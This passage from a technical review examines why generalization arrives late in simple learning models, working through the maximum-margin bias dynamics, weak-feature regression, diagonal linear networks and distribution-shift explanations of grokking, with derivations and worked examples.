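- In the default experiment of *To Grok Grokking*, features outnumber examples ten to one, and the delay grows like 1/λ as weight decay λ shrinks.
- Boursier and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derive a slow phase with the same 1/λ time scale for more general models.
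- Gning and Dohmatob prove that a weak signal can cause a long delay at any fixed r below 1, although the delay is longer still at the threshold.
- Vedantam and colleagues keep the margin of their training data fixed and obtain a delay from an imbalance between the support vectors of the two classes.

The first three cases contradict the narrower version of the conjecture, which predicts that grokking occurs near the interpolation threshold. They could still fit a broader version that allows other critical points. In *To Grok Grokking*, the long-term outcome changes at zero weight decay, and in the model of Gning and Dohmatob it changes at zero signal strength. But almost any slow process has some setting at which it stops completely. If all such settings count as critical points, the broader version means little more than that generalization is slow when something is close to preventing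 it.

A phase transition, where one exists, can delay generalization in ways other than slow drift. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* proposes that networks get trapped behind a barrier in the loss until random fluctuations from small training batches carry them over it. The logarithm of the escape time should then grow in proportion to the batch size divided by the step size. The logistic model of Beck and colleagues has no such barriers because its loss is convex, and it generalizes late even when every step uses the whole training set. Varying the batch size near the critical training fraction could therefore help show which mechanism operates in a deeper network.

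## Why can points near the class boundary be classified correctly so much later?

A slightly misplaced boundary misclassifies only the points right next to it, so it barely lowers accuracy on an ordinary test set. When Vedantam and colleagues tested a linear classifier only on points very close to the correct boundary, accuracy there took about a thousand times as long to recover as ordinary test accuracy took to reach 100%. This delay comes from how slowly logistic regression settles on a boundary, and it can occur without the near-separable noise that Beck and colleagues studied.

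### How the weights turn towards the widest margin

The maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues, from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, describes the weights after t steps on a separable training set:

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \rho(t).$$

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with $y_i\,\hat w\cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every training point. It points in the maximum-margin direction and has length 1/m, where m is the margin. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The theorem holds for any starting weights and any small enough fixed step size if the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.

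The logarithm arises because training points lose influence during training. Each point pulls on the weights with a strength of about $\exp(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i)$. Once w is close to ŵ log t, this strength shrinks like $t^{-k}$, where $k = y_i\,\hat w\cdot x_i$ equals 1 for support vectors and is larger for other points. After 1,000 steps, a point twice as far from the boundary as the support vectors has only about a thousandth of their pull. The support vectors' pull shrinks like 1/t, and summing 1/t over many steps gives log t.

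The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction of w falls only like 1/log t. The direction converges this slowly partly because the step size is fixed. Soudry and colleagues report that a follow-up method that normalizes the gradient converges at a rate of log(t)/√t.

Validation loss is a poor guide to accuracy during this period. If the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation point, the loss eventually grows like log t, because the model becomes more confident in its mistakes as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, while its validation error fell only slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%.

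A slowly turning boundary need not delay generalization at all. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proved a bound for new points from the training distribution. If every input has length at most 1 and the distribution has margin γ, the error rate after T steps on n examples is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2T} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2n},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The bound falls until T is about n and then stays close to the best that any method can guarantee from n examples. To generalize, the classifier only needs a reasonably wide margin on most of the training points, and it gets one long before it finds the widest.

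### How unequal support vectors move the boundary

Vedantam and colleagues add a trainable bias b, so the output is w·x + b, and consider data whose maximum-margin boundary passes through the origin. The learned boundary's offset from its correct position is then its distance from the origin, |b|/‖w‖. The theorem implies that this offset goes to zero, but b itself does not have to.

With the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$, the bias follows

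$$\frac{db}{dt} = \eta\left(A^+e^{-b} - A^-e^{b}\right), \qquad A^+ = \sum_{i\in +} e^{-w\cdot x_i}, \quad A^- = \sum_{i\in -} e^{w\cdot x_i},$$

where the sums run over the positive and the negative training points. Positive points push b up and negative points push it down. The two pushes balance at

$$b^* = \tfrac12\log\frac{A^+}{A^-}.$$

As training changes A⁺ and A⁻, this balance point moves, which gives the three phases that Vedantam and colleagues describe.

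In phase 1, the weights are still close to zero, so every point affects the bias about equally and A⁺/A⁻ is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. With 1,500 positive and 500 negative points, the bias balances at ½ log 3 ≈ 0.55. With equal classes, it balances at zero, which happens to be the correct value.

In phase 2, distant points have faded and the support vectors take over. Each support vector's term in A⁺ or A⁻ now shrinks like 1/t, and the terms of all other points shrink faster. The factor 1/t cancels in the ratio, so the balance point settles at a constant. If the support vectors contribute about equally, and n₊ and n₋ are their numbers in the two classes, the bias approaches

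$$b_\infty \approx \tfrac12\log\frac{n_+}{n_-}.$$

Unequal numbers therefore push b away from zero even when the classes are the same size. Vedantam and colleagues call this phase unlearning because the boundary moves away from a good position.

In phase 3, b stays near its limit while w keeps growing. The offset |b|/‖w‖ shrinks, and the boundary returns to the origin.

The limit is the bias that minimizes the exponential loss on the support vectors if the model has no other information about them. When a model can't yet distinguish the two groups, a bias towards the larger one gives the lowest loss.

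### Accuracy on ordinary points and on points near the boundary

In the experiments, the data lie in a square, with both features between −5 and 5. The correct boundary is a diagonal of the square, and no point is closer to it than 0.0005. Vedantam and colleagues trained on 2,000 points, half from each class, using full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.01 and no weight decay. The weights and bias started at zero, and training ran for 10 million steps, each a full pass (epoch) through the data.

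One test set, the standard one, comes from the same distribution as the training data. The other, the concentrated one, contains only points between 0.0005 and 0.01 from the correct boundary, a region that holds about one in 370 points from the training distribution.

Accuracy on the standard test reached 100% within about 100 epochs. On the concentrated test, it rose at first, dipped, and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. Both tests use the same classifier, so the difference comes from where the test points lie. Offsetting the boundary by 0.01 puts all the concentrated points of one class on the wrong side, reducing accuracy to 50%. The same offset misclassifies only about 0.14% of the standard test points and about three of the 2,000 training points. Turning the boundary by a tenth of a degree has a similar effect because it moves the ends by about 0.012.

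This run does not test the formula for the bias, because its maximum-margin boundary passes about 0.00083 from the origin. The two classes are equally common and symmetric, so this offset must come from chance differences between their samples. If the boundary had no tilt, about 2% of the concentrated points would stay misclassified at that final offset, however long training ran.

To control the support vectors, Vedantam and colleagues then placed 700 of the 2,000 training points exactly 0.0005 from the correct boundary, spread along its length. This forces the maximum-margin boundary through the origin and makes the planted points the only support vectors. Each class again had 1,000 points, and only the split of the planted points between the classes changed.

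| Planted support vectors (positive, negative) | Predicted limit of b | Measured b after 10 million epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 300 | 0.144 | about 0.14 |
| 382, 318 | 0.092 | about 0.085 |
| 367, 333 | 0.049 | about 0.045 |
| 350, 350 | 0 | about 0 |

The agreement is good, and the runs with unequal class sizes support the same explanation. In those runs, the bias first followed the ratio of class sizes and then moved to the value set by the support vectors. It changed sign when the larger class had fewer support vectors. The output bias of a small network trained on handwritten digits also followed the class with more support vectors.

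When the numbers of planted points were unequal, accuracy on the concentrated test fell to 50% and recovered only after about a million epochs. When the numbers were equal, there was no delay. Phase 1 ended near epoch 100 in every run, but results were recorded only every 100 epochs, starting at epoch 1, so the plots show very little of that phase.

### The misplaced boundary also misses training points

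The runs with unequal planted points are imperfect examples of delayed generalization, because the model has not fitted its training set. If the boundary stays parallel to the correct one, accuracy on the concentrated test falls below 100% only when the offset exceeds 0.0005. Any offset that large also puts the boundary past every planted point of the class it moved towards. In the run with 400 positive and 300 negative planted points, 300 of the 2,000 training points are then misclassified, so training accuracy can't be above 85% while test accuracy is low.

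The reported values confirm this. To classify the 300 negative planted points correctly with b = 0.14, the weights would need a length of at least 0.14/0.0005 = 280. Vedantam and colleagues say the length stays "of order one" throughout the run. This is loose, since test accuracy can't start to recover from 50% until the length passes 14, but the length is clearly far below 280.

The table gives more exact results from solving the training equations for this set-up. These results assume typical random points and a boundary that stays parallel to the correct one.

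| Epoch | Length of w | Bias b | Offset | Concentrated test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.12 | 0.032 | 50% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 50% | 85% |
| 1 million | 19 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 64% | 85% |
| 10 million | 50 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 87% | 85% |
| 150 million | 290 | 0.14 | 0.0005 | 100% | 100% |

The calculated bias and time of recovery both match the experiment. By this calculation, concentrated test accuracy passes 95% at about 34 million epochs, well before training accuracy does. The classifier is slow to classify points near the boundary correctly in both the training and test sets, rather than memorizing the training set first and generalizing later.

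The run without planted points is a better example because so few of its training points lie near the boundary. In that run, the model fits almost the entire training set early but still misclassifies many concentrated points. The gap arises mainly because the narrow strip near the boundary counts for much less in training accuracy than in accuracy on the concentrated points.

### The time bound does not cover these runs

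Vedantam and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the time needed to reach accuracy 1 − ε on the concentrated test. For the test region used in the experiments, it is

$$T \ge \exp\left(\frac{\kappa\,|b_\infty| - RB}{1+38\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

where R is the largest length of any input and B is an upper limit on the length of the residual ρ(t). The number κ is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. The theorem has a condition: if T₂ is the time after which |b| always stays above κ|b∞|, then log T₂ must be smaller than the exponent in the bound.

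Even if the residual were zero, the exponent could not exceed |b∞|, which is 0.144 in the most unequal run. The condition would then require T₂ < e^0.144 ≈ 1.15, so the bias would have to be close to its limit after a single step. This is impossible because the classes have equal size and the first step leaves b at exactly zero. Phase 1 alone lasts about 100 epochs, so |b∞| would have to be at least about log 100 ≈ 4.6, which would require one class to have about 10,000 times as many support vectors as the other.

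The residual makes the problem much worse. Since the margin is 0.0005, ŵ has length 2,000, and at 10 million steps the term ŵ log t has length about 32,000. The actual weights have length about 50, so the residual must cancel nearly all of that term. Soudry and colleagues' formula for the limit of the residual gives a length of about 42,000 for these data. With R ≈ 7, the exponent is then a negative number in the hundreds of thousands, so no T₂ can satisfy the condition.

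The bound would not explain a long delay even if its condition held. Vedantam and colleagues describe the generalization time as exponential in the limiting bias, but that bias is half a logarithm, so its exponential is at most the square root of n₊/n₋, which is 1.15 for 400 and 300 support vectors. The bound would guarantee a delay of about one step, far less than the roughly one million steps in the experiment.

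The observed delay occurs because the weight vector w stays short. A support vector contributes fully to the bias update, but its contribution to the weight update is proportional to its distance from the boundary, which is 0.0005. The 700 planted points therefore bring the bias near its limit within about 10,000 steps, while adding less than 0.000002 to the length of w at each step. More distant points lengthen w faster at first, but they lose their influence once the model classifies them confidently.

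Most of the growth of w in the experiments is faster than logarithmic. Without planted points, only the points within about 1/‖w‖ of the boundary still pull strongly. Their number falls as w grows, and each pulls in proportion to its small distance from the boundary, so the growth rate falls like 1/‖w‖² and ‖w‖ grows roughly like the cube root of time. With the planted points, logarithmic growth would begin only after about a billion steps. The offset in the table also falls by a factor of about 5 between 100,000 and 10 million epochs, whereas a 1/log t law would give a factor of 1.4.

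The formula for the bias still works in this regime, but for a simpler reason than the one in the theory. Because w is so short, the outputs for all the planted points are close to b, so each contributes nearly the same amount to A⁺ or A⁻. Most other points are far enough away that they now contribute little. The measured biases are good evidence that the support vectors and the bias balance as predicted, but they don't show that the logarithmic growth of w causes the delay.

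The delay depends mainly on how small the margin is relative to the spread of the data. If the planted points and the test region were both half as far from the boundary, the weights would have to grow twice as much, and the planted points' contribution to the gradient would be half as large. Recovery would then take up to four times as long. Shamir's bound depends on the margin in the same way, but it is too loose to be useful for these runs. After rescaling, the margin γ is about 0.00007, so the bound's 1/(γ²n) term is about 100,000, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

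### From grokking to delayed generalization

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, claimed grokking in its title and abstract. It used the logistic loss and included data with 1,024 features and a million training points. The October revision uses the exponential loss and keeps only the two-dimensional synthetic data. It describes the effect as delayed generalization and lists as a limitation that the delay is large only when test points lie near the boundary.

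This change was justified, because neither test set shows the usual pattern of grokking. Accuracy on standard test points is high almost from the start, and accuracy on concentrated points rises, falls and rises again. The theory in the first version, from February, was also too weak for the original claim. That version concludes that the test time is much longer than the training time when the data are spread widely compared with the margin. But by its own formulas, apart from the residual, both times are between 1 and about 1.15 steps for a 4:3 imbalance, so the test time can't be much longer.

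The February version also tested whether the 1,024-feature classifier becomes robust late in training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) had introduced the term "delayed robustness" for when deep networks learn to resist adversarial examples long after they fit the training data or generalize. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. Every 100 steps, Vedantam and colleagues attacked the whole test set by changing each feature by up to 1, in 20 small moves chosen to increase the loss, and measured accuracy on the altered points.

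An attack of this size is far too strong to reveal late robustness in that model. The correct boundary gives all 1,024 features equal weight, so changing each by 1 moves a point about 30 units towards the boundary, even after clipping to the range of the data. A typical point from the training distribution is only about 3 units away, and the concentrated points are much closer. A classifier with the correct boundary would therefore get almost every attacked point wrong, while one that always predicted "positive" would score 50%. The October revision omits the attack.

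## What happens when the feature that decides the label is weak?

A weak feature is one that varies little compared with the other features. Gradient descent changes its weight slowly, so a model can fit the training set through other features long before it gets that weight right. This can delay generalization if the weak feature is irrelevant but starts with a harmful weight, or if it is the only feature that predicts the label.

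### A harmful weight that fades slowly

In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) analyze the first case with a linear classifier on two normally distributed features. The first feature has variance 1, and its sign is the label. The second has a tiny variance ν and no relation to the label, so its weight should be zero. The classifier trains by gradient descent on squared error, with labels of +1 and −1.

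In the main version, the training set contains only points whose first feature is at least a fixed distance from zero, so there is a wide gap between the classes. The test set contains only points that the correct boundary and a second, tilted boundary classify differently. These are exactly the points that a classifier gets wrong if it puts too much positive weight on the second feature.

With many examples, the two weights evolve independently. The first quickly approaches its final value W, while the second shrinks by a factor of 1 − ην per step. If it starts at a large positive value w₂(0) and the second boundary is tilted by an angle φ, test accuracy stays at 0% for about

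$$k^* \approx \frac{1}{\eta\nu}\,\log\frac{w_2(0)}{W\tan\varphi}$$

steps. (The paper's formula multiplies by the tangent, but its derivation requires dividing by it.)

Suppose ν = 0.01, η = 0.1, the tilt is 45°, and training points are at least 1 from the correct boundary. If the weights start at 0 and 4, training accuracy passes 95% after about 6 steps. Test accuracy stays at 0% until about step 1,900 and reaches 95% at about step 4,900. Halving the variance of the second feature roughly doubles both test-accuracy times.

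This delay depends on the starting weights as well as the data. If the second weight starts at zero, it stays there and there is no delay. If it starts at −4, test accuracy is perfect from the beginning, because the errors fall on points that the test set leaves out. The theorem in the paper contains only the square of this weight, so it gives the same result for 4 and −4.

The test set also makes the failure look worse. On ordinary points from the two normal distributions, accuracy would already be about 82% at step 20 and reach 95% at about step 1,400.

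### The same distribution for training and testing

In an appendix, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob draw the training points from the same narrow region as the test points. They again derive a plateau in test error with a length of order 1/(ην), for some starting weights and tilt angles.

This version shows no delay between training and test performance. The derivation assumes unlimited examples, so training and test error are equal at every step and plateau together.

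Unequal learning speeds don't explain this plateau either. The region lies close to the correct boundary, so the first feature also takes only small values. The paper estimates that both eigenvalues of the covariance are of order ν, which makes learning slow in every direction. Only the version with different training and test distributions supports the claim that a slow direction delays generalization.

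### What happens when every direction learns at the same speed?

If unequal speeds cause the delay in the main version, making the speeds equal should remove it. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob do this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the training covariance Σ:

$$w(k) = w(k-1) - \eta\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{X^\top(Xw(k-1)-Y)}{n},$$

where the rows of X are the training inputs and Y contains their labels. The inverse cancels the covariance in the gradient, so the error in every direction shrinks by the same factor, 1 − η, at each step.

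In the example above, test accuracy would then reach 95% after about 47 steps instead of 4,900, and training accuracy would still take about 6 steps. In the published version, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2026) show simulations with starting weights of length 1, 4, 16 and 64. Larger starting weights produced longer plateaus under ordinary gradient descent, but the modified update reached perfect accuracy within a few steps in every case.

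This is strong causal evidence within the two-feature model, because only the learning speeds change while the data, starting weights and final solution stay the same. It does not show that slow directions are enough to cause a delay, since starting the second weight at zero removes the delay without changing any speed.

Egalitarian gradient descent, the method proposed for neural networks, uses a different update from the one in the two-feature model. A layer's gradient is a matrix, which can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The method keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1. In a linear model with one output, the gradient is a vector with only one singular value, so the method would only rescale it and leave the two learning speeds unequal. The two-feature result therefore does not test this method.

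In a two-layer network learning addition modulo 97, egalitarian gradient descent reduced the time to 95% test accuracy from 5,392 epochs to 116. Each epoch took about three times as long, so computing time fell about 14-fold. On a task of finding the parity of 2 relevant bits among 400, the time fell from 7,873 epochs to 109.

These results are weaker evidence about the cause of the delay. Setting every singular value to 1 also changes the size of each update, so part of the gain could come from larger steps. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also found that the two methods ended in different regions of weight space on modular arithmetic, so the intervention changed the network's solution as well as how quickly it learned.

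*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) partly addresses the concern about update size. The Muon optimizer makes the singular values of its updates nearly equal and also rescales the updates. The paper separates the effects of these two components and attributes Muon's faster grokking on modular arithmetic to the equalization, a result that held across learning rates. It also warns that comparisons of grokking speed can reverse depending on whether a network must only reach the target or also stay there.

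### When noise fits the labels first

In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the weak feature is the only useful one. It equals sy, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and s is the signal strength. The data have the same form as in the logistic model of Beck and colleagues, rescaled so that each of the d noise features has variance 1. Training and test examples come from the same distribution.

The useful feature determines the label however small s is. A small s only means that the feature needs a large weight to contribute much to the output. The model is

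$$f(x) = uv\,(sy) + w\cdot z,$$

where z contains the noise features and u, v and w are trainable. Let θ = suv be the contribution of the useful feature, so that f(x) = θy + w·z. The correct solution is θ = 1 and w = 0. Test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution.

Training minimizes half the average squared error. Because s is small, θ barely changes at first. Meanwhile, the noise weights are trained by ordinary linear regression to predict the part of the label that θ doesn't yet supply, (1 − θ)y.

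When r = d/n is below 1, chance correlations in the training set let the d noise features explain about a fraction r of the variance in the labels. The noise weights therefore approach a vector of length

$$\lVert w\rVert \approx (1-\theta)\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}.$$

At r = 0.9, noise explains about 90% of the label variance. The training loss can't approach zero yet, but most training outputs already have the right sign. Gning and Dohmatob derive a ceiling on training accuracy during this early phase:

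$$P_r = \Phi\left(\frac{r+\theta_0/(1-\theta_0)}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}}\right),$$

where θ₀ is the starting value of θ. With θ₀ = 0.01, this is 99.9% at r = 0.9 but only 85% at r = 0.5. Below about r = 0.72, training accuracy can't reach 95% early. A weak signal slows learning at any r, but it produces grokking in the usual sense only when there are enough noise features to fit nearly all the training labels.

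### Slow growth of the useful weight

Suppose u and v start equal, as Gning and Dohmatob assume. Each grows at a rate proportional to s, to the other's value and to H, the average of y(y − f(x)) over the training set. Their product then makes θ grow in proportion to its own size:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2s\,H\,\theta.$$

H measures how much of the labels the model still has to explain. Once the noise has explained a fraction r of what θ leaves over, H is about (1 − r)(1 − θ), which gives

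$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2s(1-r)\,\theta\,(1-\theta).$$

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. While θ is small, it grows exponentially over a time scale of

$$\ell = \frac{1}{2s(1-r)}.$$

The two factors in the denominator have different effects. A weak signal makes the useful weight respond slowly to the remaining error, and the noise reduces that error to 1 − r times what it would be without noise.

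A test accuracy of p requires θ/‖w‖ to reach $z_p$, the value at which Φ equals p. Substituting the length of the noise weights and solving the logistic equation gives

$$T_p \approx \ell\,\log\left(z_p\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}\cdot\frac{1-\theta_0}{\theta_0}\right).$$

For s = 0.01, r = 0.9 and θ₀ = 0.01, the time scale ℓ is 500. With a target of 95%, $z_p$ is about 1.645, so the logarithm is log(1.645 × 3 × 99) ≈ 6.19 and the model reaches the target after about 3,100 time units. This is about 6,200 steps at the step size of 0.5 used in the paper's gradient-descent runs. The table shows how the useful contribution replaces the noise.

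| Time | Useful contribution θ | Length of noise weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | 1.9 | 57% |
| 2,500 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 69% |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 91% |
| 3,500 | 0.92 | 0.25 | over 99.9% |

If the noise weights start with length 1, as in the paper's experiments, training accuracy passes 95% within about 4 time units. Test accuracy takes nearly 800 times as long to reach that level and stays close to 50% for the first third of that period. This counts as grokking even under the strict definition, which requires test accuracy to start at chance, and it happens with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The test loss rises at first because fitting the noise adds large errors on new examples.

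The delay is smaller in the squared losses. During the slow phase, the training and test losses are about (1 − r)(1 − θ)² and (1 − θ)²/(1 − r), ignoring constant factors. Their ratio stays fixed, so both fall together, late in training. The long gap in accuracy arises because the model can get nearly all the training signs right while a tenth of the label variance is still unexplained.

The delay depends only logarithmically on the starting weights. In this example, θ₀ = 0.01 corresponds to u = v = 1. Starting both at 0.1 would lower θ₀ to 0.0001 and add about 2,300 time units to the delay. If both start at exactly zero, neither ever changes and the model never learns the useful feature.

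Increasing only the amount of data can remove the delay. With ten times as many examples and the same 360 noise features, r falls to 0.09. Training accuracy reaches 95% after about 200 time units and test accuracy after about 216. The model generalizes sooner but takes longer to fit the training labels, because it can no longer fit them using the noise features.

### Near r = 1, learning the feature is not enough

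As r approaches 1, the time scale ℓ grows like 1/(1 − r). The noise weights also get longer, so θ must be closer to 1 before the model classifies new examples reliably. When θ reaches one half, test accuracy is about 63% at r = 0.9 but only about 54% at r = 0.9875.

This adds a delay of about (ℓ/2) log(1/(1 − r)) after the model has learned a fixed share of the useful feature. Near r = 1, the theory applies only if s is much smaller than (1 − r)², because otherwise the noise weights settle too slowly. With 400 examples and 395 noise features, (1 − r)² is about 0.00016.

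The fast and slow phases already overlap somewhat at r = 0.9. The slowest noise direction settles over about 380 time units, compared with ℓ = 500 for the useful feature when s = 0.01. Most noise directions settle much faster, so training accuracy still rises almost immediately, but the overlap makes 3,100 an approximation.

When r exceeds 1, the model can fit every training label exactly using the noise. H then falls to zero and the useful weight stops growing, so late generalization doesn't occur. A weak signal therefore delays generalization for a different reason than in *To Grok Grokking*, where features outnumber examples and weight decay removes harmful starting weights.

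### Weight decay can stop the model from generalizing

Weight decay shrinks u and v, which adds −2λθ to the growth rate of θ. The useful contribution then approaches 1 − β instead of 1, where

$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{s(1-r)}.$$

If β is 1 or more, θ shrinks to zero. Even a smaller β can leave too much noise in the final model. To reach a test accuracy of p, weight decay must satisfy

$$\lambda < \frac{s(1-r)}{1+z_p\sqrt{r/(1-r)}}.$$

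Gning and Dohmatob state separate conditions for r below 1 and r approaching 1, but both follow from this inequality in the appropriate limit. Their results give these outcomes for a fixed accuracy target:

| Dimension ratio | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed r below 1 | Zero or below the limit | Late generalization on a time scale of 1/(2s(1 − r)) |
| Fixed r below 1 | Above the limit | Test accuracy never reaches the target |
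| r approaching 1 from below | Zero or below the limit | Late generalization, with an extra logarithmic delay |
| r approaching 1 from below | Just above the limit | The model learns the useful feature but never reaches the target |

In the worked example, the largest weight decay that still allows 95% accuracy is λ ≈ 0.00017. A weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens the delay from about 3,100 to about 3,900 time units. A weight decay of 0.001 makes β equal to 1, so the useful contribution disappears and test accuracy ends at chance.

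When the feature that decides the label is weak, weight decay can favour a solution that only memorizes over the one that generalizes. A weak feature needs large weights, while many noise features can together fit the labels with small ones. Suppose s = 0.01 and noise features outnumber examples by 10%. Fitting the labels through noise takes weights whose squares sum to about 10, while the correct solution takes u² + v² = 2/s = 200.

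### What the experiments confirmed

Gning and Dohmatob tested the theory on randomly generated training sets of 400 examples. They solved the gradient-flow equations numerically and also ran gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. Both methods followed the same path once time was rescaled.

With 360 noise features (r = 0.9), test accuracy reached 95% at close to the predicted time when weight decay was below the limit. At s = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 kept test accuracy from reaching 95%, as predicted. At s = 0.1, every weight decay tested was below the limit, and the model generalized late.

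With 395 noise features (r = 0.9875), the model again generalized late without weight decay, at a time consistent with the formula. With a very weak signal, even a weight decay of 0.00001 kept the model from reaching 95%. In separate runs with 360 noise features and different values of θ₀, the delay grew in proportion to log(1/θ₀), as expected.

Near r = 1, one run can match the predicted delay partly by luck, so a matching curve is less precise evidence than it may seem. The growth rate of θ depends on how much of the labels the noise features leave unexplained, which varies between training sets. By a formula in the paper's proof, the standard deviation of this amount is about 21% of its average with 360 noise features and 63% with 395. In a larger experiment with 10,000 examples and 8,000 noise features, the variation is about 3%, and the measured delays were again close to the theory.

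### The delay does not need a product of weights

Replacing the product uv with a single weight shows whether the delay depends on it. The contribution of the useful feature then follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = s^2(1-r)(1-\theta).$$

The time scale becomes 1/(s²(1 − r)), which is 100,000 at s = 0.01 and r = 0.9. When the weights start at zero, training accuracy still reaches 95% after about 3 time units, but test accuracy takes about 178,000 to get there. The product therefore shortens the delay in this example by a factor of nearly 60. It speeds up learning because the useful weight grows faster as it gets larger.

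The single-weight version is a plain linear regression with zero starting weights, no weight decay, and training and test examples from the same distribution. It is strong evidence that the data can produce grokking without any non-linearity. However, the result requires data with one weak but perfectly reliable feature and almost as many strong noise features as examples.

Equalizing the learning speeds has an even larger effect here than in the two-feature model. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse training covariance makes the first update point exactly towards the correct solution, so test accuracy is perfect after one step. But inverting the covariance is most of the computation needed to solve a linear regression directly, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

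A simpler and common intervention is to divide each feature by its standard deviation before training. This would make the useful feature as strong as the noise features, so the only remaining delay would come from r being close to 1. In real data, however, the weak signal may be a combination of many features, and rescaling them one at a time might not strengthen it.

### When every weight is a product

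In a diagonal linear network, every weight comes from trainable numbers multiplied together. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyze a version in which each weight is

$$w_i = \tfrac12(u_i^2-v_i^2).$$

All the u's and v's start at the same value α, so every w starts at zero whatever the size of α. The output is still a weighted sum of the input features, but α controls how fast the weights can change. Under gradient flow with weight decay on u and v,

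$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\sqrt{w_i^2+\alpha^4e^{-2\lambda t}}\;G_i-\lambda w_i,$$

where Gᵢ is the gradient of the squared error with respect to wᵢ, up to a constant factor.

When α is large, the square root is at first close to α² for every weight, so all the weights have nearly the same speed multiplier and the network behaves like ordinary linear regression. In this regime, called lazy training, a network with more features than examples quickly fits the training set with a solution that spreads weight over many features. That solution generalizes poorly when the true rule uses only a few.

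Weight decay gradually shrinks the α⁴ term. At about

$$t_c = \frac{2\log\alpha}{\lambda},$$

that term stops dominating, and each weight's speed begins to depend on its own size. Small weights now change slowly and decay towards zero, while large ones can adjust quickly. Training enters its rich phase and approaches the solution that minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Such a penalty favours solutions that use few features. With α = 10 and λ = 0.01, the transition comes at about 460 time units, whereas the initial fit takes a time of order 1/α², or 0.01.

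The transition is short compared with the wait before it because its duration doesn't grow with α. In simulations with 200 features, the transition times for different large values of α lined up once Nishiyama and Imaizumi divided time by log α. Their derivation is not fully rigorous, but they prove the underlying equations for a closely related network with capped weights.

Two earlier results describe similar transitions. Lyu and colleagues show that, at a time near (log α)/λ, a diagonal network trained for classification switches from the ordinary maximum-margin boundary towards one that favours few features. The factor of 2 is missing because they define weight decay differently. In both cases, the transition occurs when decay has shrunk the starting values from α to about 1. Boursier and colleagues observed a diagonal network whose training loss fell quickly. Its test loss stayed high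 at first, then dropped as the weights slowly shrank.

The formula for $t_c$ includes neither the sample size nor the strength of any feature. Without weight decay, the transition never happens, and a network with large starting values keeps its dense solution. Late generalization in these networks therefore depends on the starting values and weight decay, although the transition helps only if the data have a sparse rule.

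Small starting values produce a different delay. Every weight now has to grow from near zero, so the training loss has a plateau too. With unlimited data, a feature whose true weight is w* becomes active at about

$$t = \frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{|w^*|-\lambda},$$

provided |w*| is greater than λ. With α = 0.01 and no weight decay, a feature with a true weight of 1 becomes active at about 9 time units, and one with a true weight of 0.1 at about 92. Features that matter less to the label are learned later, but this delays training and test performance alike.

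A weak feature causes grokking only if training accuracy can rise before the feature is learned. Slow learning of the useful feature delays generalization in both this model and Gning and Dohmatob's, but only theirs has noise features that let training accuracy rise first.

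## Does a difference between training and test data explain grokking?

Carvalho and colleagues argue that grokking is a statistical effect of distribution shift between training and test data, and that small training sets matter only because they create a shift. In their view, strong regularization and large starting weights can amplify grokking but don't cause it. Their experiments support the idea that a shift can delay generalization, but don't show that grokking requires one. Several linear models generalize late without any shift.

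### Classes built from subclasses

Carvalho and colleagues built two synthetic datasets whose points have 117 features, arranged in nine blocks of 13. A point's values in each block come from one of two normal distributions whose centres are 1 apart. The nine choices define 512 possible groups, and the distance between two groups is the number of blocks in which they differ. Each dataset combines some of these groups, as subclasses, into four classes.

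In the equidistant dataset, each class has two subclasses, and any two subclasses differ in exactly two blocks. A subclass is therefore no closer to the other subclass in its class than to those in the other three classes. In the equivariant dataset, each class has ten subclasses, which differ from each other in at most two blocks and from subclasses of other classes in at least four.

To create a shift, Carvalho and colleagues thin out some subclasses in the training set. A thinned subclass has f times as many examples as an ordinary one, and the ordinary subclasses get more examples to keep the total the same. With one thinned subclass per class, 2,000 examples in total and f = 0.2, their formula gives the 84 examples per thinned subclass and 416 per ordinary one mentioned earlier. With 4,000 examples and f = 0.01, it gives 10 and 990. Setting f = 0 removes the thinned subclasses. Because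 the total is fixed, this design can separate the effect of the shift from that of sample size.

They also describe a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a ResNet, a type of image classifier, and used its internal features to sort the images of each digit into clusters. Sampling these clusters unevenly gives a training set with the same digits as the test set but a different mix of writing styles. The paper says this test validates its findings but reports no results from it.

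### Thinning delays generalization, and removal can prevent it

The main experiments used a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network of fully connected layers, with a test set of 10,000 points, and averaged ten runs for each setting. The paper reports accuracy only as plotted curves, without exact accuracies or delays.

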